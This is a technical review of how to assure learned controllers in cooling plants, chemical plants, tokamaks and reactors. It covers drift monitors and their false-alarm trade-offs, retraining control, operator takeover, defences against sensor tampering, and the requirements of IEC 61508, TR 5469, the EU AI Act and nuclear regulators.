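A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong, and the detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the first alarm. A more sensitive monitor has a shorter delay but more false alarms. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them interrupts the controller about 105 times a year, or once every three and a half days. Five such monitors with independent errors would interrupt it about ten times a week. If the plant has four real faults a year and a single monitor catches them all, fewer than 4% of its alarms are genuine, and operators will soon expect every alarm to be false.

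Suppose fouling has cut the hall's cooling by 10%, so the air warms by about 0.05 °C more per step than the model predicts. Suppose also that random prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One error above 0.31 °C | 105 | 17 hours |
| One error above 0.43 °C | 1 | 44 days |
| Daily average error above 0.016 °C | 1 | About a day |

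Averaging errors over a day makes the small fault easy to find, but it is too slow for a failed cooler, which would overheat the hall long before the day was over. An owner can use both a fast rule for large errors and a slow rule for small ones. The figures assume errors at different steps are independent. In a real hall, the weather can push errors in the same direction for hours, so a daily average would need a higher threshold.

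Measured comparisons of monitors come from simulation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight monitors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, with 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. Every fault left the monitors at most 334 steps to raise an alarm. The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the monitors.

| Monitor | Chance that a faulty step scores above a normal one | Delay (steps) | Normal steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are caught |
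|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 87% | 272 | 38% |
| Statistics over a moving window | 84% | 49 | 38% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72% | 132 | 64% |
| Distance from training data | 65% | 109 | 74% |
| Running sum of deviations | 50% | 146 | 81% |

The prediction-error monitor was the best at separating faulty steps from normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error seen in fault-free test data. When the spacecraft's response drifted gradually, this monitor took 326 steps on average to raise an alarm, so it rarely did so during the flight. The moving-window monitor took 81 steps. For a stuck engine command, the monitor that best separated the fault from normal flight would flag 51% of normal steps if set to catch 95% of faulty ones. At one step every five minutes, that would be 147 false alarms a day.

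One of the eight monitors had looked good only because its score changed during a normal flight. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal flights at the same step, that monitor did little better than chance. Seasons could cause the same mistake in a cooling plant, so a monitor tuned in spring needs a test on fault-free summer data. A lander is also a poor model for a chiller, and a running sum may well work better on a plant that stays near one operating point. The published accounts of the Google, Trane and Yokkaichi controllers give neither false-alarm rates nor detection delays.

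In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) observe that most monitoring raises an alarm without specifying the response. Their system checks a small sample of recent cases, calculates an upper limit on the current risk, and uses that limit to choose a response. They tested it on image data and a synthetic data stream. In a plant, checking a case might mean sending a technician with a reference thermometer. Before the handover, the owner can write down a response to each alarm, such as an immediate switch to the fallback for an impossible reading and a calibration visit for a slow drift.

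### Retraining as a plant modification

Retraining is one response to drift, but it replaces the component that the owner approved. Chemical plants review a change to a valve or pipe before making it, and a change to a controller's weights should be reviewed in the same way. Which safety evidence must be produced again depends on the assumptions behind the original evidence.

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
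|---|---|
| New weights | Simulated faults, proofs about the network, shadow mode, a limited live period, the estimate of demands on the protection system |
| Sensor replaced or recalibrated | Comparison with a second sensor, checks of units and limits, the policy's and the filter's responses to the new readings |
| Wider setpoint limits | Hazard analysis, simulations and proofs over the added range, then a limited live trial there |
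| New software between the policy and the equipment | Hardware-in-the-loop tests, including loss of communication and handover |
| Equipment cleaned or replaced | Accuracy of the plant model, then every proof or filter whose error allowance the new plant exceeds |

A proof that the runtime filter works for any policy still holds after the weights change, but not if a new sensor has a larger error, or a cooler has less capacity, than the filter assumes. The count of failure-free hours restarts with each new version, unless the owner can justify pooling hours across versions.

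To freeze a version, the owner has to save the weights and the software that runs them, along with the list of inputs, the unit conversions and the constraints, because the same weights behave differently if any of these last three changes. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they were building a new model and could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work.

That plan works if the plant still matches the old model. The Trane controller, for example, had learned to offset chiller sensors that read 2 °F too high. Suppose a technician corrects the sensors, the team retrains the controller, and a fault in the new version forces a return to the old one. The old version would still apply the offset and send out water 2 °F too warm. The backup version therefore needs retesting whenever the plant changes, even if its weights have not changed.

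A controller that learns online, changing its weights while it runs the plant, is the hardest kind to assure because testers never have a finished version to examine. It also produces its own training data, so a bad command can affect what it learns next, and it may learn to treat readings from a slowly failing sensor as normal. Daily retraining poses a milder form of the problem, but if each update has a 0.1% chance of adding a dangerous fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one in a year is 31%.

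In aviation, the US regulator, the FAA, wants separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which is fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. It told industry that designers can assure learned AI as part of system design and validation, Urban Air Mobility News reports. The agency warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

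A plant owner can get much of the benefit of online learning by training a copy of the controller on new data while the approved version stays in control, then testing the copy and releasing it as a new frozen version. The plant runs on older weights in the meantime, but this should make little difference for slow changes such as fouling.

### Operator takeover

An operator may have very little time to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. If cooling stops when the hall is at 25.5 °C, the air reaches the temperature limit in 15 minutes. A monitor that waits for two bad readings to avoid false alarms can use up ten of those minutes. If the hall had been at 24 °C, the air would have taken 30 minutes to reach the limit. Each degree warmer that a controller runs the hall to save energy therefore leaves operators ten minutes less to respond to a failure.

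A failure at a conventional cooling plant shows how long a response can take. On 30 August 2023, a voltage dip stopped the chillers serving two halls of a Microsoft data centre in Sydney. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives the timeline. The dip came at 08:41 UTC, and within two minutes five chillers had failed to restart. The first alerts from storage and database monitoring came at 10:30. By 11:15 repeated attempts to restart the chillers had failed, and at 11:34, almost three hours after the dip, the decision was made to shut down equipment in both halls.

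Only one of the plant's two standby chillers worked, according to Data Center Dynamics. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that the staff followed the written emergency procedure without success and could not restart the chillers by hand once the water loop was too warm. Information Age reports that three people were on duty. Microsoft temporarily raised the night team to seven, but later judged that three would have been enough if they had restarted the chillers in order of load, according to Data Center Dynamics. An emergency procedure for a learned controller therefore needs to be rehearsed against the clock with the night shift's actual staffing, and it needs to state clearly when each step stops being possible.

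Operators also lose practice. At Yokkaichi, the controller now makes the valve adjustments that operators used to make by hand, so someone who joined after 2022 may never have controlled the column manually in bad weather. Scheduled periods of manual or conventional control would maintain this skill and test the fallback, but would lose some of the energy savings. The public accounts of the Yokkaichi, Trane and Google controllers contain no measurements of how quickly operators take over or how their skill changes.

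Operators' trust in a controller also affects how they respond. Those who distrust it may switch it off unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents with confidence in AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. At Yokkaichi, some operators were uneasy about the AI at first, but a staff member later described it as 100% reliable. An operator who believes that may wait too long to intervene when the controller is wrong.

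The handover itself can disturb the plant. In a bumpless transfer, the new controller starts from the old one's last command. For a PID controller, this means setting the integral term at the moment of handover to

$$I_0 = u_{\text{last}} - K_p\,e - K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

Suppose the learned controller is cooling the hall with an effort of 0.60, and the air is steady at 26 °C when a PID controller with a setpoint of 25 °C takes over. With the error measured in degrees above the setpoint and $K_p = 0.2$, the proportional term gives 0.20, so the integral term has to start at 0.40 to keep the effort at 0.60. If it started at zero, the cooling would drop by two thirds just as the operator took over.

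A bumpless transfer, in which the fallback controller starts from the learned controller's last command, is wrong when that command caused the alarm. For example, if the learned controller has switched the cooling off at 26.5 °C, the fallback would start with no cooling when the hall has only one control step left before the temperature limit. The fallback therefore needs a separate emergency mode that applies full cooling immediately.

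### Tampering with sensors and network links

The monitors above are designed to detect accidental faults, and an attacker can choose false readings that pass them. Someone who lowers the hall's temperature reading by an extra 0.02 °C at each step, a fifth of the random error, can make the reading 2 °C too low in just over eight hours. If the attacker then stops lowering it further, the day's average prediction error shifts by only 0.007 °C, less than half the threshold in the table. A second sensor on separate wiring would show the difference, unless the attacker could reach it too.

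An attacker could also record an hour of steady readings and replay them. The replayed readings would be in range, close to the training data and consistent with the model. Small deliberate changes in the cooling effort can expose a replay, because the recorded temperatures do not respond to them. A change of 0.1 should change the air temperature by 0.13 °C per step, which can be distinguished from the random error after a few repetitions.

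Delayed readings were the second-hardest fault for the spacecraft monitors to detect, but a plant can detect them without statistics by putting a time stamp and a counter on every message. These also reveal missing and repeated readings, and a cryptographic signature reveals altered ones. Missing readings need a strict rule. The Trane controller filled short gaps with earlier measurements, within a time limit that the team could adjust. In the data hall with the cooling off, a reading 15 minutes old could be 1.5 °C too low, or 3 °C in a surge, so an attacker could cause harm just by blocking messages.

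Remote control gives attackers another way in. The on-site check that Gamble and Gao describe stops commands outside the limits, but not a series of permitted commands that repeatedly starts and stops a chiller. The local system therefore also has to limit how fast and how often settings change. Nobody should be able to alter those limits over the link that carries the commands. If the link to the cloud fails, an on-site timer has to start the fallback.

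A controller that retrains on plant data can also preserve the effects of an attack. If someone biases a sensor for several weeks, the next version may learn to compensate and keep doing so after a technician has repaired the sensor. The owner then has to remove the affected data, retrain from an earlier date and repeat the tests for new weights. This is possible only if the owner kept the raw data and a record of which data each version was trained on.

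## What standards and regulators require

An outside assessor or regulator would also want to see much of the evidence described so far. How much they want depends on whether the learned controller is part of a safety function or only works next to one. The functional safety standards apply in full to a network that determines when to trip the plant. If the network only sets water temperatures and an independent trip protects the equipment, the standards apply mainly to the trip.

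### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

According to slides from ISA SafeSec (2024), an industry event, process plants usually follow IEC 61511, and companies that develop safety products usually follow IEC 61508. IEC 61511 covers programs written in the restricted languages of safety controllers. It refers developers who use a general-purpose language to IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, and a neural network would normally fall under that part.

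Both standards organise the work as a lifecycle, from hazard analysis to decommissioning. The draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has clauses on the safety requirements specification, the validation plan, design, coding, testing, integration with the hardware, validation and later modification. All of this work then undergoes a functional safety assessment.

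The standard rates software by systematic capability, a score from 1 to 4. The score expresses confidence that the software has few enough design faults for a given safety integrity level (SIL), provided its user follows the safety manual. A developer normally earns the score by using techniques that the standard grades by level. A record of trouble-free use can sometimes replace these techniques, but it has to be as long as the 3/T bound requires.

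The current edition of IEC 61508-3 (IEC 2010) mentions artificial intelligence in one row of a table of design techniques. The row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it doesn't squarely cover a network that decides when to close a valve. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, treats the row as a general rule that AI is not recommended above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after justifying it during safety planning and agreeing the reasons with the assessor. The blog post also quotes a passage from another part of the series that allows AI to support supervisory actions in diverse channels.

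A developer who resolves that row must still address all the others. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, assesses each technique in the software tables. Its full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The last column below applies the report's assessments to learned controllers.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Use with AI, according to TR 5469 | Meaning for a learned controller |
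|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to the design | Applies | A reviewer can trace a temperature limit to a test or a penalty, but not to particular weights |
| Probabilistic testing | Applies, with a stated target probability and a specified test set | The number of runs limits what the test can prove |
| Formal proof | Possible in part, hardly for a whole system | A proof can cover one limit and one plant model |
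| Coding standards | Suitable for the libraries, very difficult for the model | Clean code can run a bad policy |
| Limits on module size | Count parameters or layers instead of lines | No agreed maximum exists |
| Impact analysis before a change | Applies, with planned changes foreseen in advance | The owner should write the retraining procedure before the handover |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate | The TCV policy had no memory, so this answer looks too sweeping |

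The same report notes that the row on AI is under review for the next edition.

### The third edition

BSI, the British standards body, has published the scope of the draft third edition of Part 1 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft replaces the single row with three "software technology classes". It applies on its own to Class I algorithms, but to Class II algorithms only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offers no such route for Class III, although a note allows a SIL for the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer for neural networks, and a buyer could easily assume that the rating covers the network.

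IEC's catalogue entry shows the software part reaching the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. If the Class II specification comes later, the standard will refer developers to a document they can't yet buy.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), classifies AI on two scales. It describes both as examples, so they are guidance, not requirements. One scale, the usage level, depends on what the AI does for the safety function.

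| Level | Role of the AI | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | No |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system without such decisions, for example in diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | No |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, and the resulting function cannot | No |
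| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Yes |

The technology class depends on how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain elements from several classes. For example, the library that multiplies the matrices may be Class I, while the deep network it runs is more likely Class II or III.

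At levels A to C, a Class II element must meet an additional set of requirements. For a Class III element at those levels, no suitable set was known when the report came out, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text. At level D, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for every class, so an owner with a network that nobody can fully assure has a strong reason to aim for that level.

### Three controllers on these scales

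| Controller | Usage level | Likely class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling optimiser with independent protection | C, or D if something caps its effect on protection | II or III | At C, extra requirements for Class II and no accepted route for Class III; at D, existing methods for either |
| Plasma controller on a machine that survives disruptions | C or D | III | Existing methods are enough only at D |
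| Plasma controller that alone prevents a dangerous disruption | A1 | III | No accepted route |
| Network that triggers a shutdown | A1 | II at best | Extra requirements if Class II, no accepted route if Class III; no learning in service |

(The classes are a judgement from the published evidence, since no assessor has classified these controllers in public.)

The cooling optimiser needs more than a separate trip protecting the plant to qualify for level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which a learned controller can easily do even when the trip is wired separately. The owner also needs something that limits how often the controller can trigger the trip.

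One possibility is a lockout that removes the learned controller from service for the rest of the year after the first trip it causes. The controller can then cause at most one demand a year, whatever its weights. An analyst would assume another 0.088 demands a year for the fallback controller, so the pressure vessel from the earlier example needs a trip system with a probability of failure on demand of about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, just inside SIL 3. Such a system is expensive, but the calculation no longer depends on any claim about the policy. The lockout has to be conventional equipment that the policy can't reset. It also has to attribute trips correctly, so a cautious owner would count every trip, whatever its cause.

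For existing cooling plants, the two levels differ most in how they treat learning in service. The Trane controller retrained every day, so at level C the owner would have to treat each new version as a modification with its own impact analysis. Automatic daily retraining without a review is hard to distinguish from online learning, which TR 5469 permits only at level D.

A plasma controller could belong near either end of the scale. On TCV, a lost plasma rarely damages anything, and functional safety mainly concerns injury and the environment, though in some cases it also covers equipment. On a machine where a disruption could endanger people or release radioactive material, vertical control might be a continuously operating safety function at level A1, unless another system limits the consequences. A policy with 266,280 parameters and no robustness proof has little chance of approval at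 that level. It is better to design the building, the vessel and a separate mitigation system to handle any disruption.

A network used as the safety function itself has to do something that a simple threshold can't. In the 61508 Association's example of a pressure trip, the electronics contribute less than 0.1% of the probability of failure, so replacing them with a network would gain nothing and add a new source of systematic faults. A predictor of tearing instabilities is a more plausible candidate, because no single sensor gives a clear warning of them. Even at SIL 1, the complete function, including the shutdown equipment, would need to succeed on about 30 representative demands in a row.

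Engineers can avoid part of this problem if they can remove the hazard instead of guarding against it. ISO/IEC list three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: inherently safe design, protective devices, and information for users. TR 5469 covers AI only in the second step. At PUR-1, an auxiliary control rod too weak to cause an accident would belong to the first step, and nobody would have to classify the policy that moves it.

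### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The specification that the new edition of IEC 61508 relies on for Class II has three parts. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group from the international committees for AI and functional safety is writing it. The reason, according to an earlier proposal published by BSI, is that the existing general standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

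| Part | Content | Latest public milestone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024; German national project began in February 2025 |
| 2 | Guidance | Registered in May 2024; later proposal through BSI |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee-draft vote closed in April 2026 |

The catalogue entries for Part 1 and Part 2 still show the 2024 registration and are probably out of date. For Part 3, the ISO/IEC entry gives 11 April as the end of the vote and the IEC entry gives 10 April. A committee draft is still open to technical changes, so a developer who designs to it may have to redo some of the work.

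Little public information is available about the draft requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for Part 1, lists requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. They cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used as a development tool. A cooling optimiser protected by a conventional trip falls into the second category. The abstract gives no error rates or test lengths. Developers are expected to use the specification together with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace the hazard analysis or the calculation for the trip.

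### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a plant controller can qualify as one in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a pressure vessel, that EU law already requires a third party to assess. It can also fall under Annex III, whose entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

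The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety or property. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. (An owner should check the definition in the amended text before relying on the older wording.)

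The second half of that definition supports treating a data-centre cooling optimiser as high-risk. It covers any component whose malfunction endangers property, which includes servers that could overheat, even if the component has no protective purpose. The Act's recital on critical infrastructure refers to a list that includes data-centre services, and one of the recital's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The failed restart in Sydney shows how quickly a loss of cooling can force operators to shut equipment down.

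The same recital also provides the best argument on the other side. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits that description because a data centre can run without one, but cooling control doesn't, because the servers need it all the time. The optimiser is intended to save energy, and if independent cut-outs work, its malfunction costs money and disrupts service without endangering anybody.

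An energy optimiser with independent protection is probably outside the entry. But a recital can't override an article, and a supplier who sells to many sites doesn't know whether each has working cut-outs. The supplier should at least make working cut-outs a written condition of use. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but an example about cooling or energy management would carry more weight with an inspector than either argument here.

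How the AI regulator treats a controller can depend on what its owner claims for it. Under IEC 61511, an owner may count a filter on the ordinary control system as a small reduction in risk. If that filter contains trained networks, as the Trane controller's did, the owner is in effect claiming that the networks fulfil a safety function. An owner who relies on that claim in the risk analysis can't easily tell the AI regulator that the software only saves electricity.

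Most of the publicised controllers would fall outside the Annex III entry even if they ran in the EU. Campuses and blocks of shops aren't among the listed kinds of critical infrastructure, and making butadiene doesn't count as supplying gas, though treating natural gas, as at Fadhili, might. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which should cover most tokamak experiments.

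The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and build in event logging. It must also show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The plant owner, as the deployer, must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor operation and keep the logs for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a declaration under this entry doesn't mean an outside body has tested the controller.

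Two provisions apply to retraining. If a system keeps learning in service, its provider has to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the planned change procedure in TR 5469, and one document could probably satisfy both.

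### Nuclear regulators

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be together with how much autonomy the AI has. They also want developers to build on existing nuclear safety engineering, consider the people who work with the system, and manage the AI throughout its life. The paper contains principles rather than licensing rules, so it sets no acceptable failure rate.

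The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already defined levels of autonomy in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. At level 1 the machine offers insight to a person who decides, at level 2 it collaborates in the decision, at level 3 it decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it acts without human intervention. Yokkaichi started at about level 1, when operators typed in the settings they accepted, and moved to level 3 at the handover. PUR-1's remote controller was also at about level 3.

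The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a review, published in 2024, to find where its regulatory guides might not fit AI. Some of the potential gaps arise because a guide assumes that a person will carry out an action. A gap in a guide is easier to fix than one in a regulation, but until the NRC fixes it, an applicant has to propose its own method and persuade the reviewers to accept it.

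Existing US rules already limit what a learned controller could do at a reactor:

- Only licensed operators may manipulate the controls. Reactors have long used automatic controllers under an operator's supervision, so this doesn't exclude a learned one, but it is an obstacle for microreactor developers who want no operator at all.
- The design criteria for power reactors require enough separation that a failure in the control system leaves the protection system able to do its job. Protection must also cope with a single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal.
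- A licensee may change its plant without prior approval only if the change passes a list of tests. One is that it must not increase the frequency of an analysed accident by more than a minimal amount, and another is that it must not create the possibility of a different type of accident.

The last rule would complicate retraining. A licensee would have to show that new weights do not noticeably raise the demand rate or introduce a new kind of fault, and the tests described earlier can support the first claim far better than the second. If separate hardware limited the rod's speed and reach, the licensee could make the same argument for every version of the controller.

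British practice puts more weight on how the developer built the software. When a safety system depends heavily on software, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects evidence of excellence in production and, separately, independent measures that build confidence in the finished product. A learned policy could do reasonably well on the independent measures, but its developer would have difficulty providing the production evidence, because reviewers can't trace a specification into the policy's weights.

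The July 2026 demonstration at PUR-1 is the most concrete later step involving a reactor. Idaho National Laboratory says the approach was consistent with NRC requirements because the remote system worked alongside the reactor's safety controls rather than replacing them. This is the laboratory's description, not a finding by the regulator, and it supports only this arrangement on a low-power research reactor. The laboratory also mentions a 2025 demonstration of secure communications with the reactor but gives no test results.

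### Fusion machines

A fusion machine cannot have a runaway chain reaction, and several countries regulate it less strictly than a fission reactor. In April 2023, the NRC's commissioners chose to regulate fusion under the rules for radioactive by-product material, which also cover particle accelerators. Congress confirmed that approach in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Massachusetts runs its own radiation licensing under an agreement with the NRC, so the state regulates radiation at SPARC. In Britain, the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from nuclear site licences and leaves them to HSE and the environmental regulators. France, by contrast, licenses ITER as a nuclear installation.

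Under the lighter regime, the regulator is concerned mainly with tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel), materials that neutrons have made radioactive, and the doses that either could cause. A plasma controller matters to that regulator only if losing the plasma could release some of this material or expose somebody to radiation. If the vessel and building can contain the worst disruption, the owner can choose the controller largely on commercial grounds, and the insurer may examine disruptions more closely than the radiation inspector does.

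### AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and assurance, and build oversight and fail-safe practices into the system.

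The agencies warn about several problems that appear in the cases above, including model drift, operators who lose their skills and alarms that distract them. They also advise against leaving safety decisions to large language models. That advice doesn't apply directly to a small control policy, but it will matter if vendors start putting chatbots between the operator and the controller.

The agencies prefer network designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems permanent access to the plant network. This is their hardest recommendation for a cloud-based controller to meet, because the controller has to send commands back in every few minutes. An advisory system can work this way because a person reads its suggestions and enters them. For a controller, the owner can move the trained policy onto a computer inside the plant and leave only the training outside, or keep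 the incoming link and restrict it to a few setpoints that local equipment checks. The first option is safer because losing the connection stops only the updates, and it lets the owner review each new version before installing it.

### Certification and the published evidence

No public account of the tokamak, cooling, chemical or reactor cases mentions an assessor certifying a reinforcement-learning controller for a safety function. The search also covered public pages on IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, and material on TR 5469 and TS 22440. It didn't cover assessment companies' certificate registers, and not every certificate is public, so an assessor may have certified such a controller.

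The lack of certificates is unsurprising, because other equipment handled the safety functions in the industrial and reactor cases, and none of the policies needed a certificate. Buyers should check what a certificate covers. According to TR 5469, one widely used program for running trained networks is certified, but that certificate does not show whether a network run on it will keep a vessel below its pressure limit.

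The table compares the evidence these standards and regulators call for with what has been published for the known cases. AMLAS-RL offers a structure for assembling such evidence into a safety case, but its only worked example is a simulated vehicle.

| Evidence | Where the demand comes from | Published so far | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of demands on protection | IEC 61511, TR 5469 level C | Yokkaichi: four years without problems caused by the model | Counts of trips, interlocks and hand-backs |
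| Independence of protection | IEC 61511, US reactor criteria | Yokkaichi, Fadhili and PUR-1: existing safety systems stayed in place | Lists of shared sensors, valves, power supplies and networks |
| Safety requirements traced to tests | IEC 61508-3 | Trane: 83 constraints, and how often the plant met those on measurements | A hazard analysis for any live plant |
| Behaviour under faults | IEC 61508-3, EU AI Act if high-risk | TCV and DIII-D: some lost plasmas described in detail | Numbers of attempts, results with staged sensor and actuator faults |
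| Control of changes | IEC 61508-3, EU AI Act if high-risk, US reactor rules | Trane: model checks before deployment; Yokkaichi: a plan to return to the old model | Tests repeated for each version |
| Human oversight | EU AI Act if high-risk, CISA and partners | Google, Trane and Yokkaichi: people can switch the controller off | Takeover times and results of drills |
| Security of remote control | IEC 61511, CISA and partners | Google: commands checked in the cloud and on site; PUR-1: secure communications demonstrated | Independent attack tests, behaviour when the link fails |
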